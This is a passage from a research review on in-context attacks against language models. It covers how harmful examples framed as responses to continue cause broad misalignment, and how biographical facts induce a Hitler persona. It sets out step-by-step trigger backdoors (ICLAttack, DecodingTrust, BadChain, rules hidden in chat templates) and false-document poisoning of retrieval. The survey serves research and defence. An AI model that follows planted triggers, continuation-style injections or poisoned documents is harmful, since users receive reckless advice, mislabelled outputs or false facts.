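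Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied the same protocol to the same Llama model with 15 other personas. Ten were historical figures such as Charles Darwin and Richard Nixon, and five were generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model took on the identity in 10% of answers when given six facts, 25% with ten and 50% with 32. Rates for famous characters reached 80–100%, while those for obscure ones stayed at 0%. The effect therefore replicates, but six facts seems to be the threshold for one of the best-known people in history rather than a general one.

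It is also unclear how much the model's "identity" has changed. A reader of the forum post tried to repeat the experiment by putting 15 of the pairs into a single user message, followed by the question about gender roles. In the two replies the reader quoted, Llama either remarked that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone or gave a neutral guess at that person's views. Berczi and colleagues answered that they had seen the same thing, and that a persona induced through the context is largely role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change in how the model internally represents truth, which supports this view. If it is right, the alignment score partly measures how well Llama impersonates Hitler.

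Two quoted replies are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model given the same facts can either answer in the voice those facts imply or analyse them.

### The same harmful answers as examples and as documents

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether harmful text in a prompt affects a model differently when the prompt also invites the model to continue it. According to the paper, Afonin and colleagues had shown that narrow bad examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment, and had explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context. But such prompts present the harmful answers as a series of responses and end with a blank for the next one. The model both reads harmful text and is invited to produce more of it, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. Liu and colleagues call this invitation "continuation framing",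 meaning that the prompt presents text as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult.

Their main experiment ran as follows:

1. They took eight harmful answers from a public dataset of risky financial advice, or from a similar one about extreme sports.
2. In the demonstration version, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question and a blank response.
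3. In the document version, the same eight answers appeared word for word as snippets to consult, without the original questions.
4. They put 64 test questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro after each version, and then repeated the whole procedure with new answers until they had used ten separate sets of eight for each subject.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every response for alignment (a) and coherence (h), both from 0 to 100. A response counted as misaligned if

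h ≥ 50 and a < 30

The broad misalignment rate is the share of all responses that meet both conditions. The coherence condition keeps gibberish from being counted as malicious. Incoherent responses stayed in the total, so a prompt that only confused the model could not raise the rate.

With financial advice, the rate was 30.6% after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 20 to 41). With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%, a gap of 31.6 points before rounding (about 22 to 42). The gap varied with the choice of answers, from 11 to 41 points across the ten financial sets, but demonstrations did more harm in every set. If the framing made no difference, the probability that all ten sets would favor the same framing would be 2 in 1,024.

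Some of the 64 test questions may be related to the examples, since they include items about quick money and physical risk. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every question that touched on finance, danger, health, illegality or a person in acute difficulty, without looking at the results. On the remaining 35, the rates were 28.6% against 1.1% for the finance examples and 31.4% against 1.4% for the sports examples. The rate was higher after demonstrations on about three-fifths of these questions.

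They also wrote the prompts in four layouts and used 35 new questions from public tests of character traits. The gap appeared in all eight combinations of layout and subject and ranged from 51 to 68 points. It was larger probably because those questions are designed to bring out bad traits.

The judge seems reliable for this comparison. Two people labelled 320 responses without knowing which version had produced each one, and a third person settled their few disagreements. The human rate for financial demonstrations was 31.3%, compared with the judge's 27.5% on the same sample. For financial documents, both rates were zero.

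The subject of the examples also matters. Bad medical advice had only a weak effect (4.7% after demonstrations). Examples that stated false beliefs but gave no harmful advice produced a gap of 16.4 points, which is perhaps more surprising than the results for reckless advice.

### What makes the model continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including their layout, their heading and whether they include the original questions. Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers to Gemini in eight ways to separate the effects of these differences, and collected 128 responses to each.

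| Presentation of the eight answers | Broad misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with the next response left blank | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without the heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's responses, plus an instruction to continue | 52.3% |
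| Documents, plus an instruction to continue | 68.0% |

The zero for negative examples is not very informative, because the label marks the answers as bad. The version with other people's cases is a better control, because it keeps the question-and-answer layout without marking the answers as bad. Its rate is still below 1%, so the layout cannot be the cause. Presenting the examples as documents doesn't protect the model either, since documents with an instruction to continue had the highest rate of all. The rate depends on whether the prompt directs the model to continue in the same way, and a blank at the end of a series of responses apparently works as an implicit instruction to do so.

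Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for fine-tuning in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on machine-generated instruction-response pairs with the same content did. They suggest that the response structure or the machine-generated phrasing could be responsible. Phrasing can't explain the gap in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the answers are identical in both versions.

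The instruction to continue might have done harm regardless of the text it referred to. To check this, Liu and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they varied the instruction and the content independently. They wrote safe documents on the same subjects as the harmful ones, matched in length to within two words, and used the 35 strictly unrelated questions.

| Content | Instruction | Finance | Sports |
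|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | 0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | continue | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | none | 0% | 0% |
| Safe | continue | 0% | 0% |

Neither harmful content nor the instruction has much effect alone. For finance, the whole 54.3 points comes from the combination.

### Earlier answers and tool results

Chat applications also label text by role, marking some of it as the model's own earlier replies and some as the output of a tool, such as a search function. Liu and colleagues placed the same harmful answers in each of these roles in genuine multi-turn histories, and ended the conversation with or without an instruction to continue the earlier pattern. They tested Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 with three sets of answers.

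| Model and subject | Own replies, neutral | Own replies, continue | Tool output, neutral | Tool output, continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

With the instruction, Gemini continued the pattern whether it appeared in tool output or in what looked like Gemini's own replies. Grok continued it from what looked like its own replies but almost never from tool output. Liu and colleagues measure this difference by subtracting the instruction's effect when the pattern is in tool output from its effect when the pattern is in the model's own replies. For finance, the difference is about 3 points for Gemini, which is indistinguishable from zero, and about 34 for Grok. The Grok result is uncertain because it depends on three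 sets of examples and seven groups of questions, and it is not significant at the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests.

In the neutral columns, eight harmful replies presented as the model's own earlier turns produced a rate of 0–4.8%. On the same 35 questions, Gemini's rate was above 50% when similar answers appeared as a written-out series with a blank at the end. Harmful behavior earlier in a conversation therefore doesn't necessarily spread to other subjects, at least over eight replies and in these two models.

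The absolute rates here are probably too low. An independent rater checked a small sample of Gemini's responses to the instruction and judged all 11 misaligned, while the judge model had flagged only two. The rater judged none of the neutral responses misaligned, so the difference between the two groups remains, though its size is uncertain.

### Models that showed little or no effect

Liu and colleagues found no misaligned responses from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5 after either demonstrations or documents. This was a quick screen with only 32 responses per condition, so finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The screen rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but could have missed a smaller one. In a larger test, Grok's rates after plain demonstrations were only 10.9% for finance and 12.5% for false beliefs. The rates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were 6.2% for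 false beliefs and close to zero for finance.

Older open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples. They mostly refused or became incoherent. Yet Llama and two other open models took on the Hitler persona, possibly because openly reckless examples make models refuse and harmless biographical facts do not. This is only a guess, because the two attacks were tested on different models and in different ways. If it is correct, a filter that looks for harmful content would catch the less effective of the two attacks on open models.

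The number of examples also had different effects in the two studies. In Llama, the persona appeared only after several facts, and more facts strengthened it. Gemini's rate after financial demonstrations was already about 40% with two examples, stayed there up to eight, and then fell to 27% with 16 and 9% with 32, as refusals became more common. The S-shaped curve from the Bayesian account only rises, so it does not fit this decline. Liu and colleagues used a single collection of examples and caution that the decline may come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt.

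Broad misalignment rates also have a more general problem as a measure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models with similar rates can behave badly in very different ways. They add that the rates depend on the small set of questions used, the choice of judge and the thresholds. Liu and colleagues partly address this criticism, since their gap persists with new questions, a second judge and several coherence thresholds. Still, a 30% rate on their questions is weak evidence of how often a user asking ordinary questions would get harmful advice.

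### Obedience as an explanation

Liu and colleagues conclude that in susceptible models, continuation framing turns narrow bad examples into broad misalignment, and that exposure to harmful text does not. They also raise an obvious objection, that this misalignment is not emergent because a model that follows instructions will behave badly when told to imitate bad behaviour and well when told to imitate good behaviour.

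For the experiments with an explicit instruction, I think the objection is largely correct.

A model that follows the instruction to preserve the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier text will be reckless about everything. Both accounts predict the difference between 54.3% and 0%, so that comparison can't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues also tried prompts that described a misaligned persona but gave no examples. Gemini's rate was then 68.8% in the financial version and 42.2% in the sports version, as expected if the model was obeying the prompt.

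The plain demonstrations are harder to explain as ordinary compliance, because those prompts contain no explicit instruction to imitate the examples. Few-shot examples do work as an instruction, but the model still has to infer what that instruction is. Eight reckless answers about money fit both "be reckless about money" and "be reckless". Gemini acted on the broader rule in nearly a third of its responses, even though the users had asked about something unrelated. The Hitler facts can also be read narrowly or broadly, and the effect is more than ordinary compliance because the model could have followed either reading.

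Grok's results also count against the simplest version of the objection. The same user gave the same instruction in both cases, but Grok followed it for its own apparent replies and not for tool output. In one response it explicitly declined to continue the pattern. Obedience could explain this only if it depended on where the text came from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the two kinds of history also differ in structure.

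In gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, Liu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that corresponded to harmful content combined with an instruction to continue. Pushing the activations along or against that direction changed behaviour no more clearly than pushing them along control directions, so the researchers make no claim about what inside the model causes the effect.

Whether the model was obeying, playing a role or doing something else makes no difference to the person who receives the advice, but it matters a good deal to an attacker. Someone who can only add harmful documents gains almost no influence over unrelated answers, even when a retrieval system selects the documents. Adding "continue in this style" to a document works on Gemini, but that is prompt injection. An attacker who can write to an application's few-shot examples needs no such command, because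 the application already presents those examples as behaviour to copy.

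## Planted triggers: how reliably they switch behaviour

Users will probably notice if an attacker makes a model misbehave all the time. An attacker can avoid this with a trigger, so that the model misbehaves only when the input contains the trigger. Researchers call this a backdoor. Anthropic also uses the term for triggers planted through training data, but the backdoors in this section exist only in the context window.

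### A test with four conditions

A high attack success rate does not prove that a trigger works, because the phrase might have the same effect in an ordinary prompt, or the poisoned examples might push every answer towards the planted label. To rule out both, a tester has to run the eligible items in four conditions: with and without the trigger, after poisoned examples and after clean ones. If R is the share of items that get the planted output, the effect of the planted rule is a difference of differences:

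D = [R(poisoned, trigger) − R(poisoned, no trigger)] − [R(clean, trigger) − R(clean, no trigger)]

The left-hand bracket is how much the phrase changes the answers after poisoned examples, and the right-hand bracket is how much it would change them without the poisoning. The next table gives three invented cases, each with 100 good reviews and the planted label *negative*.

| Invented case | Poisoned, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Clean, no trigger | D |
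|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working trigger | 80% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 70 points |
| Gloomy phrase | 80% | 8% | 77% | 5% | 0 |
| Blanket bias | 80% | 78% | 7% | 5% | 0 |

The attack success rate is 80% in every row, but only the working trigger does what the attacker wants. The gloomy phrase, something like "what a waste of an evening", makes a review sound bad whatever examples come before it. With the blanket bias, the examples have led the model to call nearly everything negative. With 100 reviews in each condition, the working trigger's D of 70 has a margin of error of about 12 points, assuming the conditions are independent.

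D is less informative when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the phrase alone produces the planted label 77% of the time, poisoning can add at most 23 points. The choice of clean examples also matters, because if the phrase appears in none of them, the test compares a phrase the model has seen before with one it hasn't. A stricter control would put the phrase in equal numbers of good and bad examples.

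### ICLAttack: a trigger with correct labels

An attacker can plant a trigger without a single wrong label. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, call their method for doing this ICLAttack. On film reviews it works like this:

1. The attacker picks a target label, *negative*, and a harmless sentence about having watched a 3D film.
2. The attacker prepares a prompt with about 12 correctly labelled reviews.
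3. The attacker adds the sentence to the end of some of the negative reviews, typically four to six, and to none of the positive ones.
4. Someone submits a good review that ends with the same sentence.
5. The model has met that sentence only in bad reviews, and it labels the good review negative.

In a variant, the trigger is the wording that joins a review to its label, such as "This sentence was" instead of "It was". The attacker uses the new wording in some of the negative examples and again after the user's review, so the review itself contains nothing unusual.

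The reason this works is less obvious than the reason reversed labels work. A reversed label is evidence against the normal rule, but here every example fits the normal rule. The examples do link the sentence to bad reviews, since five occurrences would all fall in bad reviews by chance only about one time in 32. But they don't establish how the model should label a good review that contains the sentence.

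Zhao and colleagues make the strong assumption that the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the prompt, and that users can only submit queries. They describe a third-party spam filter whose examples someone has tampered with, so that any message containing the trigger gets through. An attacker with that much access could instead write the rule into the prompt as an instruction, or change the filter's verdicts directly. The main advantage of using examples is that a person who checks the prompt will find nothing mislabelled.

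They tested 15 open models, from 1.3 billion to 180 billion parameters. The datasets were SST-2 (film reviews, target *negative*), OLID (tweets, target *not offensive*) and AG's News (news topics, target *world*). These are the attack success rates for Meta's OPT models, with the trigger in the example texts:

| Model | SST-2 | OLID | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 98.68% | 100% | 99.47% |
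| OPT-2.7B | 94.50% | 100% | 97.24% |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.78% | 100% | 92.25% |
| OPT-13B | 93.18% | 100% | 90.66% |
| OPT-30B | 85.15% | 100% | 98.95% |

The headline average is 95.0% for the OPT models across the three datasets. The plain average of these figures and the matching ones for the wording variant is about 96%. Clean accuracy hardly changed in most cases. Larger models were not consistently safer. OPT-66B reached 98.24% on the film reviews, while Falcon-180B, the largest model in the study, reached 86.58%.

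### How much of the 95% comes from the trigger

Attack success rates cover only one of the four conditions. Clean accuracy is indirect evidence of what happens without the trigger. The paper reports the trigger's effect after clean examples only for film reviews and three models.

The evidence for those three models is good. When the sentence appeared in an unpoisoned prompt, OPT-1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B called only 0.99%, 1.32% and 2.64% of good reviews negative, so it has little effect by itself. Poisoning could also have made the models more likely to call any review negative, but their accuracy on ordinary reviews limits how large that bias can be. Poisoned OPT-1.3B still labelled 88.03% of ordinary reviews correctly. If half of the reviews were good, as the published percentages suggest, and all its mistakes were on good reviews, it would have called about 24% of good reviews negative without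 the trigger, and D would still be about 74 points. The same worst-case calculation gives at least 76 points for OPT-2.7B and 80 for OPT-6.7B.

On the tweets, the attack success rates of 100% may mostly reflect models that label every tweet inoffensive, and nothing in the published results rules this out. The published percentages fit a test set of 858 tweets, of which 239 are offensive and therefore count towards the attack success rate. A model that labelled every tweet inoffensive would have a clean accuracy of 72.1% and an attack success rate of 100%. OPT-1.3B's accuracy before any poisoning was 72.14%. After poisoning, the OPT models scored between 71.9% and 75.6%, which is not much better than labelling every tweet inoffensive.

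On the news topics, the OPT models had a clean accuracy of about 70% to 75% with four labels, so they were not giving one answer to everything. There is also no obvious reason for a sentence about a film to make an article look like world news. But if at least four of the 12 examples were poisoned *world* articles, that topic had more than the three it would have in an even split, and majority-label bias may explain some of the effect.

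Leaving the tweets out lowers the OPT average by less than two points, so the main result would hold. Only the three cases with a control show how much of that result the planted rule causes.

### Changed labels: the DecodingTrust settings

An earlier and larger evaluation, *DecodingTrust* (2023), includes trigger attacks that do change labels. The target was GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the task was again film reviews, and the planted label was *positive*. Each prompt had 16 examples, which the researchers poisoned in three ways:

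- **Half of a mixed set.** They drew 16 reviews at random, put the trigger in eight of them and labelled those eight positive. Since about half of any random selection is positive already, only about four labels became wrong.
- **Half of a negative set.** They drew 16 negative reviews, put the trigger in eight and labelled those eight positive. All eight labels were wrong, and the other eight reviews kept the label *negative*.
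- **All of a mixed set.** They put the trigger in all 16 and labelled everything positive, so about eight labels were wrong.

The table shows attack success rates for four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Model | Half of mixed set | Half of negative set | All of mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | GPT-3.5 | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| Rare word | GPT-4 | 11% | 89% | 71% |
| Fixed sentence | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 22% | 34% |
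| Fixed sentence | GPT-4 | 38% | 97% | 73% |
| Sentence structure | GPT-3.5 | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Sentence structure | GPT-4 | 21% | 32% | 46% |
| Biblical style | GPT-3.5 | 12% | 21% | 29% |
| Biblical style | GPT-4 | 19% | 35% | 54% |

GPT-4's jump from 11% to 89% is the most instructive result, because both sets have eight examples with the trigger. In the mixed set, a model can treat about four wrong labels as noise and keep judging sentiment. In the negative set, half of the labels are wrong, and the trigger predicts each of them exactly. So the number of labels that only the trigger can explain seems to matter more than the share of examples that contain it, as one would expect from the Bayesian account.

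GPT-3.5's highest figure, 55%, is weaker evidence of a trigger effect than it looks, because the model's clean accuracy fell to 76% in that setting. If the test set was balanced and all the mistakes were on negative reviews, the model called 48% of negative reviews positive without the trigger, which would leave as little as 7 points for the trigger itself. GPT-4's clean accuracy stayed at 94%, so by the same calculation at least 59 of its 71 points depend on the trigger. The results do not include a test of the trigger after clean examples. This hardly matters for a rare word, since GPT-4's 11% in the mixed set is already a rough ceiling on the word's effect alone.

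### BadChain: a false reasoning step

These attacks mostly fail on problems that take several steps to solve. A model that works through a sum and arrives at 20 is unlikely to write 42 just because a few examples have strange answers.

In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) got around this by poisoning the reasoning in worked examples. In some examples, the question ends with a trigger (a string of symbols or a rare phrase), and the solution is correct until an extra final step multiplies the result by 2.1 and gives that as the answer. For other tasks, the extra step moves a multiple-choice answer forward by one letter, inverts a yes or no, or reverses a string of letters.

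Across six reasoning benchmarks, the attack's average success rate was 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. When Xiang and colleagues kept the trigger and the changed answer but left out the false step, the rate never exceeded 18.3%. They also asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger phrase. In most cases, its explanations linked the phrase to the extra multiplication when the examples contained the false step, and gave it no significant role when they didn't. Sampling ten solutions and taking a majority vote, which usually makes a model more accurate, generally left the attack as strong or made it stronger.

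These rates count every response in which the model carries out the planted step, even if the final answer is not the one the attacker wanted. A stricter rate, which counts only the exact target answer, can be much lower. On competition mathematics with the symbol trigger, Llama 2 carried out the planted step 82.4% of the time but gave the target answer only 5.0% of the time. It solved only about a third of these problems without an attack, and the planted step multiplies the result by 2.1, so a wrong result misses the target. For GPT-4 on primary-school mathematics, the two rates were 97.0% and 89.0%. So stronger models appear more susceptible partly because they follow the planted step more often and partly because they get the rest of the problem right more often.

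The no-trigger condition also matters in the yes-or-no task, because the target answer is the wrong answer, which models often give without a trigger. GPT-3.5 gave it 61.7% of the time with the trigger, but its clean accuracy under attack was 71.8%, so it was wrong on about 28% of questions without the trigger. The trigger therefore added about 34 points to the rate of target answers, far less than the headline 94.3% for this case. Arithmetic is a cleaner test, because a model is very unlikely to multiply a correct answer by 2.1 by accident.

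Xiang and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, assume the attacker has a great deal of access. The attacker can edit the user's prompt, including the final question, perhaps by running a dishonest prompt-writing service or by intercepting the prompt on its way to the model.

### A marker that switches a persona

A trigger can also control a model's persona, not only its labels. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, whose biographical facts made Llama answer as Hitler, also tried to confine that persona to part of a conversation. They mixed the facts with an equal number of ordinary answers in which an AI says, for example, that it has no birthplace. They put a pair of formatting markers around the biographical facts but not around the ordinary answers.

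When the test question had the same markers, the model identified as Hitler in nearly 100% of answers. Without them, it answered more like the normal assistant. When the researchers put the markers around the ordinary answers instead, the persona appeared when the question had no markers.

The swap is a better control than a clean prompt. The markers have opposite effects in the two versions, so their influence on their own cannot explain the result. The content of the examples is the same in both versions, which rules out a blanket bias. Berczi and colleagues report that, in both versions, the behaviour attached to the markers took hold after fewer examples than the behaviour without them. The markers may make those examples stand out, though this is a guess. The doubts about the dose curve from the same post also apply to this experiment, and the persona may be role-play.

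The *Terminator* prompts work similarly, with a date as the trigger. With 1984 in the prompt, the share of evil answers from GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 70% to 79%. With 1995, when the film's machine is a protector, the share stayed between 2% and 8% for both GPT-4.1 and Llama. But here the models had probably learned in training which year went with which machine, so they did not have to learn the rule from the context.

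### What makes a trigger reliable

Triggers usually work more often when more of the examples are poisoned. When Zhao and colleagues tested ICLAttack on film reviews, its success rate rose quickly as they poisoned more examples, and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. BadChain's success rate also generally rose with the share of poisoned examples, except on the multiple-choice task. Xiang and colleagues suspect that this exception was due to which examples they poisoned.

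The form of the trigger matters about as much. On the same film reviews, across the five OPT models from 1.3B to 30B, a meaningless two-letter word averaged 52%, a particular sentence structure averaged 72%, and the fixed sentence averaged 94%. GPT-4 was also easier to trigger with words or sentences than with structure or style, at least when half of a negative set carried the trigger.

ICLAttack's success depends heavily on where the trigger sentence is placed. Its 94% average is for a sentence at the end of the review, directly before the label. When Zhao and colleagues moved the sentence to the beginning, in both the examples and the test review, the average fell to 19%, and the rate for OPT-6.7B fell from 99.78% to 36.19%. This drop is hard to reconcile with a model having learned the rule "reviews with this sentence are negative", because that rule applies wherever the sentence appears.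 The drop is easier to explain if the model copies whatever followed the same words earlier in the prompt. The paper's sample prompts support the copying explanation, because the film reviews with the trigger are labelled *bad*, while another negative review is labelled *negative*. ICLAttack's results may therefore be better evidence of copying in older open models than of models inferring rules from examples.

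GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern in *DecodingTrust*. A trigger word worked best at the beginning of the review (48% and 85%) and worst at the end (34% and 67%). GPT-4's 67% has a spread of 51 points, presumably a standard deviation. A spread that wide is possible only if some runs succeeded almost completely and others failed almost completely, so an attacker could not rely on any single prompt.

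The effect of the order of the examples is even less clear. According to the text of *DecodingTrust*, poisoned examples are more effective close to the test question, but the accompanying table lists GPT-3.5 at 62% with the poisoned examples first and 6% with them last, so one of the two must be wrong. Other researchers measured a recency bias in GPT-3, which would support the text.

How much the trigger's position in the test question affects BadChain depends on the task. This result comes from a test on GPT-4 that kept the trigger at the end of the example questions.

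| Task | End | Middle | Beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics | 97.0% | 6% | 10% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 95.6% | 17% | 27% |
| Competition mathematics | 82.4% | 46% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 99.6% | 99% | 100% |
| Yes or no | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Joining letters | 92.6% | 91% | 91% |

An attacker who controls the whole prompt can put the trigger where it works best, but one who relies on other people to write the question can't. In a working application, the trigger may not reach the model at all.

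Defences that alter the text have mixed results. Translating the input into German and back left ICLAttack's average success rate almost unchanged at 93.6%. Rewriting the text's sentence structure lowered the average to 67.7%, but also cut clean accuracy by 12.6 points. Some defences' effects varied widely between models. A filter that removes improbable words did not lower the attack's success rate on OPT-6.7B, but lowered it from 85% to 45% on OPT-30B. Against BadChain on primary-school mathematics, shuffling the steps of the worked examples reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7%, and the model's accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling every word almost eliminated the attack, but also lowered accuracy to 53.5%, removing much of the benefit of having examples.

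Stating the trigger rule in the prompt, rather than only showing it through examples, makes the largest difference. In *DecodingTrust*, researchers took the weakest setting, in which half of a mixed set of examples was poisoned, and added a sentence to the task description naming the trigger and its label. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 11% to 100%, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. On GPT-3.5 it rose from 17% to 35%.

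Newer models show the same gap. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a stated rule in the chat template, the code supplied with an open model that arranges the conversation into one text for the model to read. The template puts the rule among the standing instructions, where the user never sees it. For closed models, the researchers put the rule directly into the standing instructions. They compared the stated rule with one to three poisoned examples.

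Their success rate includes items that already belong to the target class, so a trigger that does nothing scores about 50% on a task with two labels. The next table gives their results for film reviews with a rare word as the trigger. The middle column recalculates the rate using only items outside the target class, assuming the models labelled the target-class items correctly.

| Model | Three examples | Eligible items only | Stated rule |
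|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.25% | about 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.12% | about 6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.62% | about 13% | 100% |

The comparison puts poisoned examples at some disadvantage because it used only a few, while ICLAttack used at least four and *DecodingTrust* eight or more. It shows that a few poisoned examples do little to these models, but not whether a dozen would do more. Wang and colleagues also calculated the no-effect rate from the number of classes instead of running the triggered items through a clean prompt. That omission hardly matters with a stated rule and a rate of 100%, but it does matter for a figure like 53%.

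On a task with 14 labels, three poisoned examples raised Gemini's rate to 33%, compared with the 7% expected if the trigger had no effect. Accuracy on clean inputs also fell from 94% to 82%, so the examples were confusing the model as well as planting a trigger. That drop would make the attack easier to notice.

A stated rule can also fail. When Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, sorted product reviews into six categories, the rule had no measurable effect (16.58%, compared with 16.67% without it). On the same task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 36% and Gemini reached 99.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model follows instructions. That explanation also fits GPT-4's results in *DecodingTrust*. If it is correct, this attack should become stronger as models get better at following instructions.

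At least one result suggests that the trend may not continue. *AKRASIA* (2026) presents a trigger attack on models that reason about program code. Its average success on Gemini 3.5 was 98.8% when the planted output was fixed and 96.4% when it varied, and its success on most of the other models was above 85%. The attack did worst on GPT-5.5, although it had reached up to 98.4% on GPT-4. The researchers suspect that OpenAI has added an undisclosed defence. This is conjecture, and their figures for GPT-5.5 are inconsistent, since one sentence gives it the highest rate of all. If they are right, the defence presumably targets instructions that look planted. It might be much less effective against a prompt like ICLAttack's, which contains no such instruction and no wrong labels.

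## False facts in the context: when the model repeats them

A single false document, like the travel article that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, may be enough to make a model tell users something untrue. The poisoner doesn't need a trigger or a set of examples. Most researchers who study such knowledge conflicts want to know whether models use retrieved documents well, and few consider an attacker. Their results are still relevant to poisoning, because a false document reaches the model in the same way as a true one.

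### The knowledge-conflict experiment

The usual experiment compares a model's answer to a question before and after it reads a passage that contradicts that answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, ran a careful version on eight models. (This is a different Xie from the one who proposed the Bayesian account.) One of their questions asks for the capital of the Kingdom of France, and the procedure goes like this:

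1. They ask the model without any context and keep its answer, Paris, along with a short background passage that the model writes in support. They drop the question if the model says it doesn't know.
2. They pick a different answer of the same type, Néma, which is a town in Mauritania. ChatGPT then writes a passage in favour of Néma, with details such as a royal palace and a listing on the French government's website.
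3. Another model checks that each passage really supports its answer.
4. They show the model its own passage about Paris and ask again. If the answer changes even then, it was not firm, and they drop the question.
5. They show the model the passage about Néma and ask it to choose between Paris, Néma and "uncertain".

The result is the memorisation ratio,

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

where f_m is the number of questions on which the model keeps its original answer and f_c is the number on which it switches to the passage's answer. The adoption rate is 1 − M. Suppose that over 100 questions a model keeps 30 answers, switches on 60 and chooses "uncertain" on 10. M is then 33% and the adoption rate is 67%, because uncertain answers count on neither side.

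A firm answer can be wrong. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT was right 44.6% of the time and wrong 44.4% of the time, and Xie and colleagues kept both the right and the wrong answers. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff. The conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger, so a model that switched to the passage's answer corrected an error.

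### Why early results disagreed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) made false passages by swapping one name for another. One passage names Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, as the guardian of the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. Models often kept their original answers, on up to 20% of questions in one dataset and up to 75% in another, according to Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. Models therefore seemed to rely too heavily on their training.

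Xie and colleagues suspected that the passages were flawed. When they swapped names themselves, the results included a sentence describing London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C., but much of that sentence still points to Washington, so the answer is partly based on the text. Larger models were less likely to accept swapped names than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they are better at detecting inconsistencies.

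Coherent passages like the one about Néma, by contrast, made the models abandon most of their original answers. With two such passages in the context and none supporting the original answer, the eight models kept that answer on only 1.7% to 15.8% of the PopQA questions. On a second dataset, made up of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, they kept it on 2.6% to 44.9%. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model kept its answer after seeing a single passage. Most involved either common sense that is hard to override or a passage that did not directly contradict the answer.

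Kortukov and colleagues objected that both designs give invented text to a model that already has the right answer, whereas people mostly use retrieval to correct a model that is wrong or out of date. So they kept only the questions that a model got wrong and gave it a real document containing the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and was given a document in which he caught cholera. Across six datasets and three open models, the models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept its old answer in 1.6% of cases, corrected it in 77.0% and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%, so it failed to extract the right answer far more often than it stuck to the old one.

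| Study | Passage | Model's original answer | How often the model kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | one name swapped | right | up to 20% or 75%, by dataset |
| Xie and colleagues, PopQA | coherent, written by ChatGPT | right or wrong | 1.7–15.8% |
| Kortukov and colleagues | real document | wrong | 0.1–6.2% |

The quality of the passage is probably the main reason for the disagreement, but the rows differ in other ways too. A model's answers are presumably less stable on facts it gets wrong, so its answers to Kortukov and colleagues' questions may have been easier to change whatever the document was like. The comparison within Xie and colleagues' study is better evidence because they tried both kinds of passage on the same models and dataset. It is also more worrying for defenders, because an attacker has no reason to write bad passages and ChatGPT produced good ones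 on request in 2023.

### When the context contains both answers

Retrieval systems usually return several pages. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found that the top ten Google results gave conflicting answers to about a quarter of the unambiguous factual questions they tested. An attacker's page will therefore often appear alongside a correct one.

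Xie and colleagues varied the number of passages on each side. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of PopQA questions on which each kept its original answer, excluding "uncertain" responses.

| Passages for original answer | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
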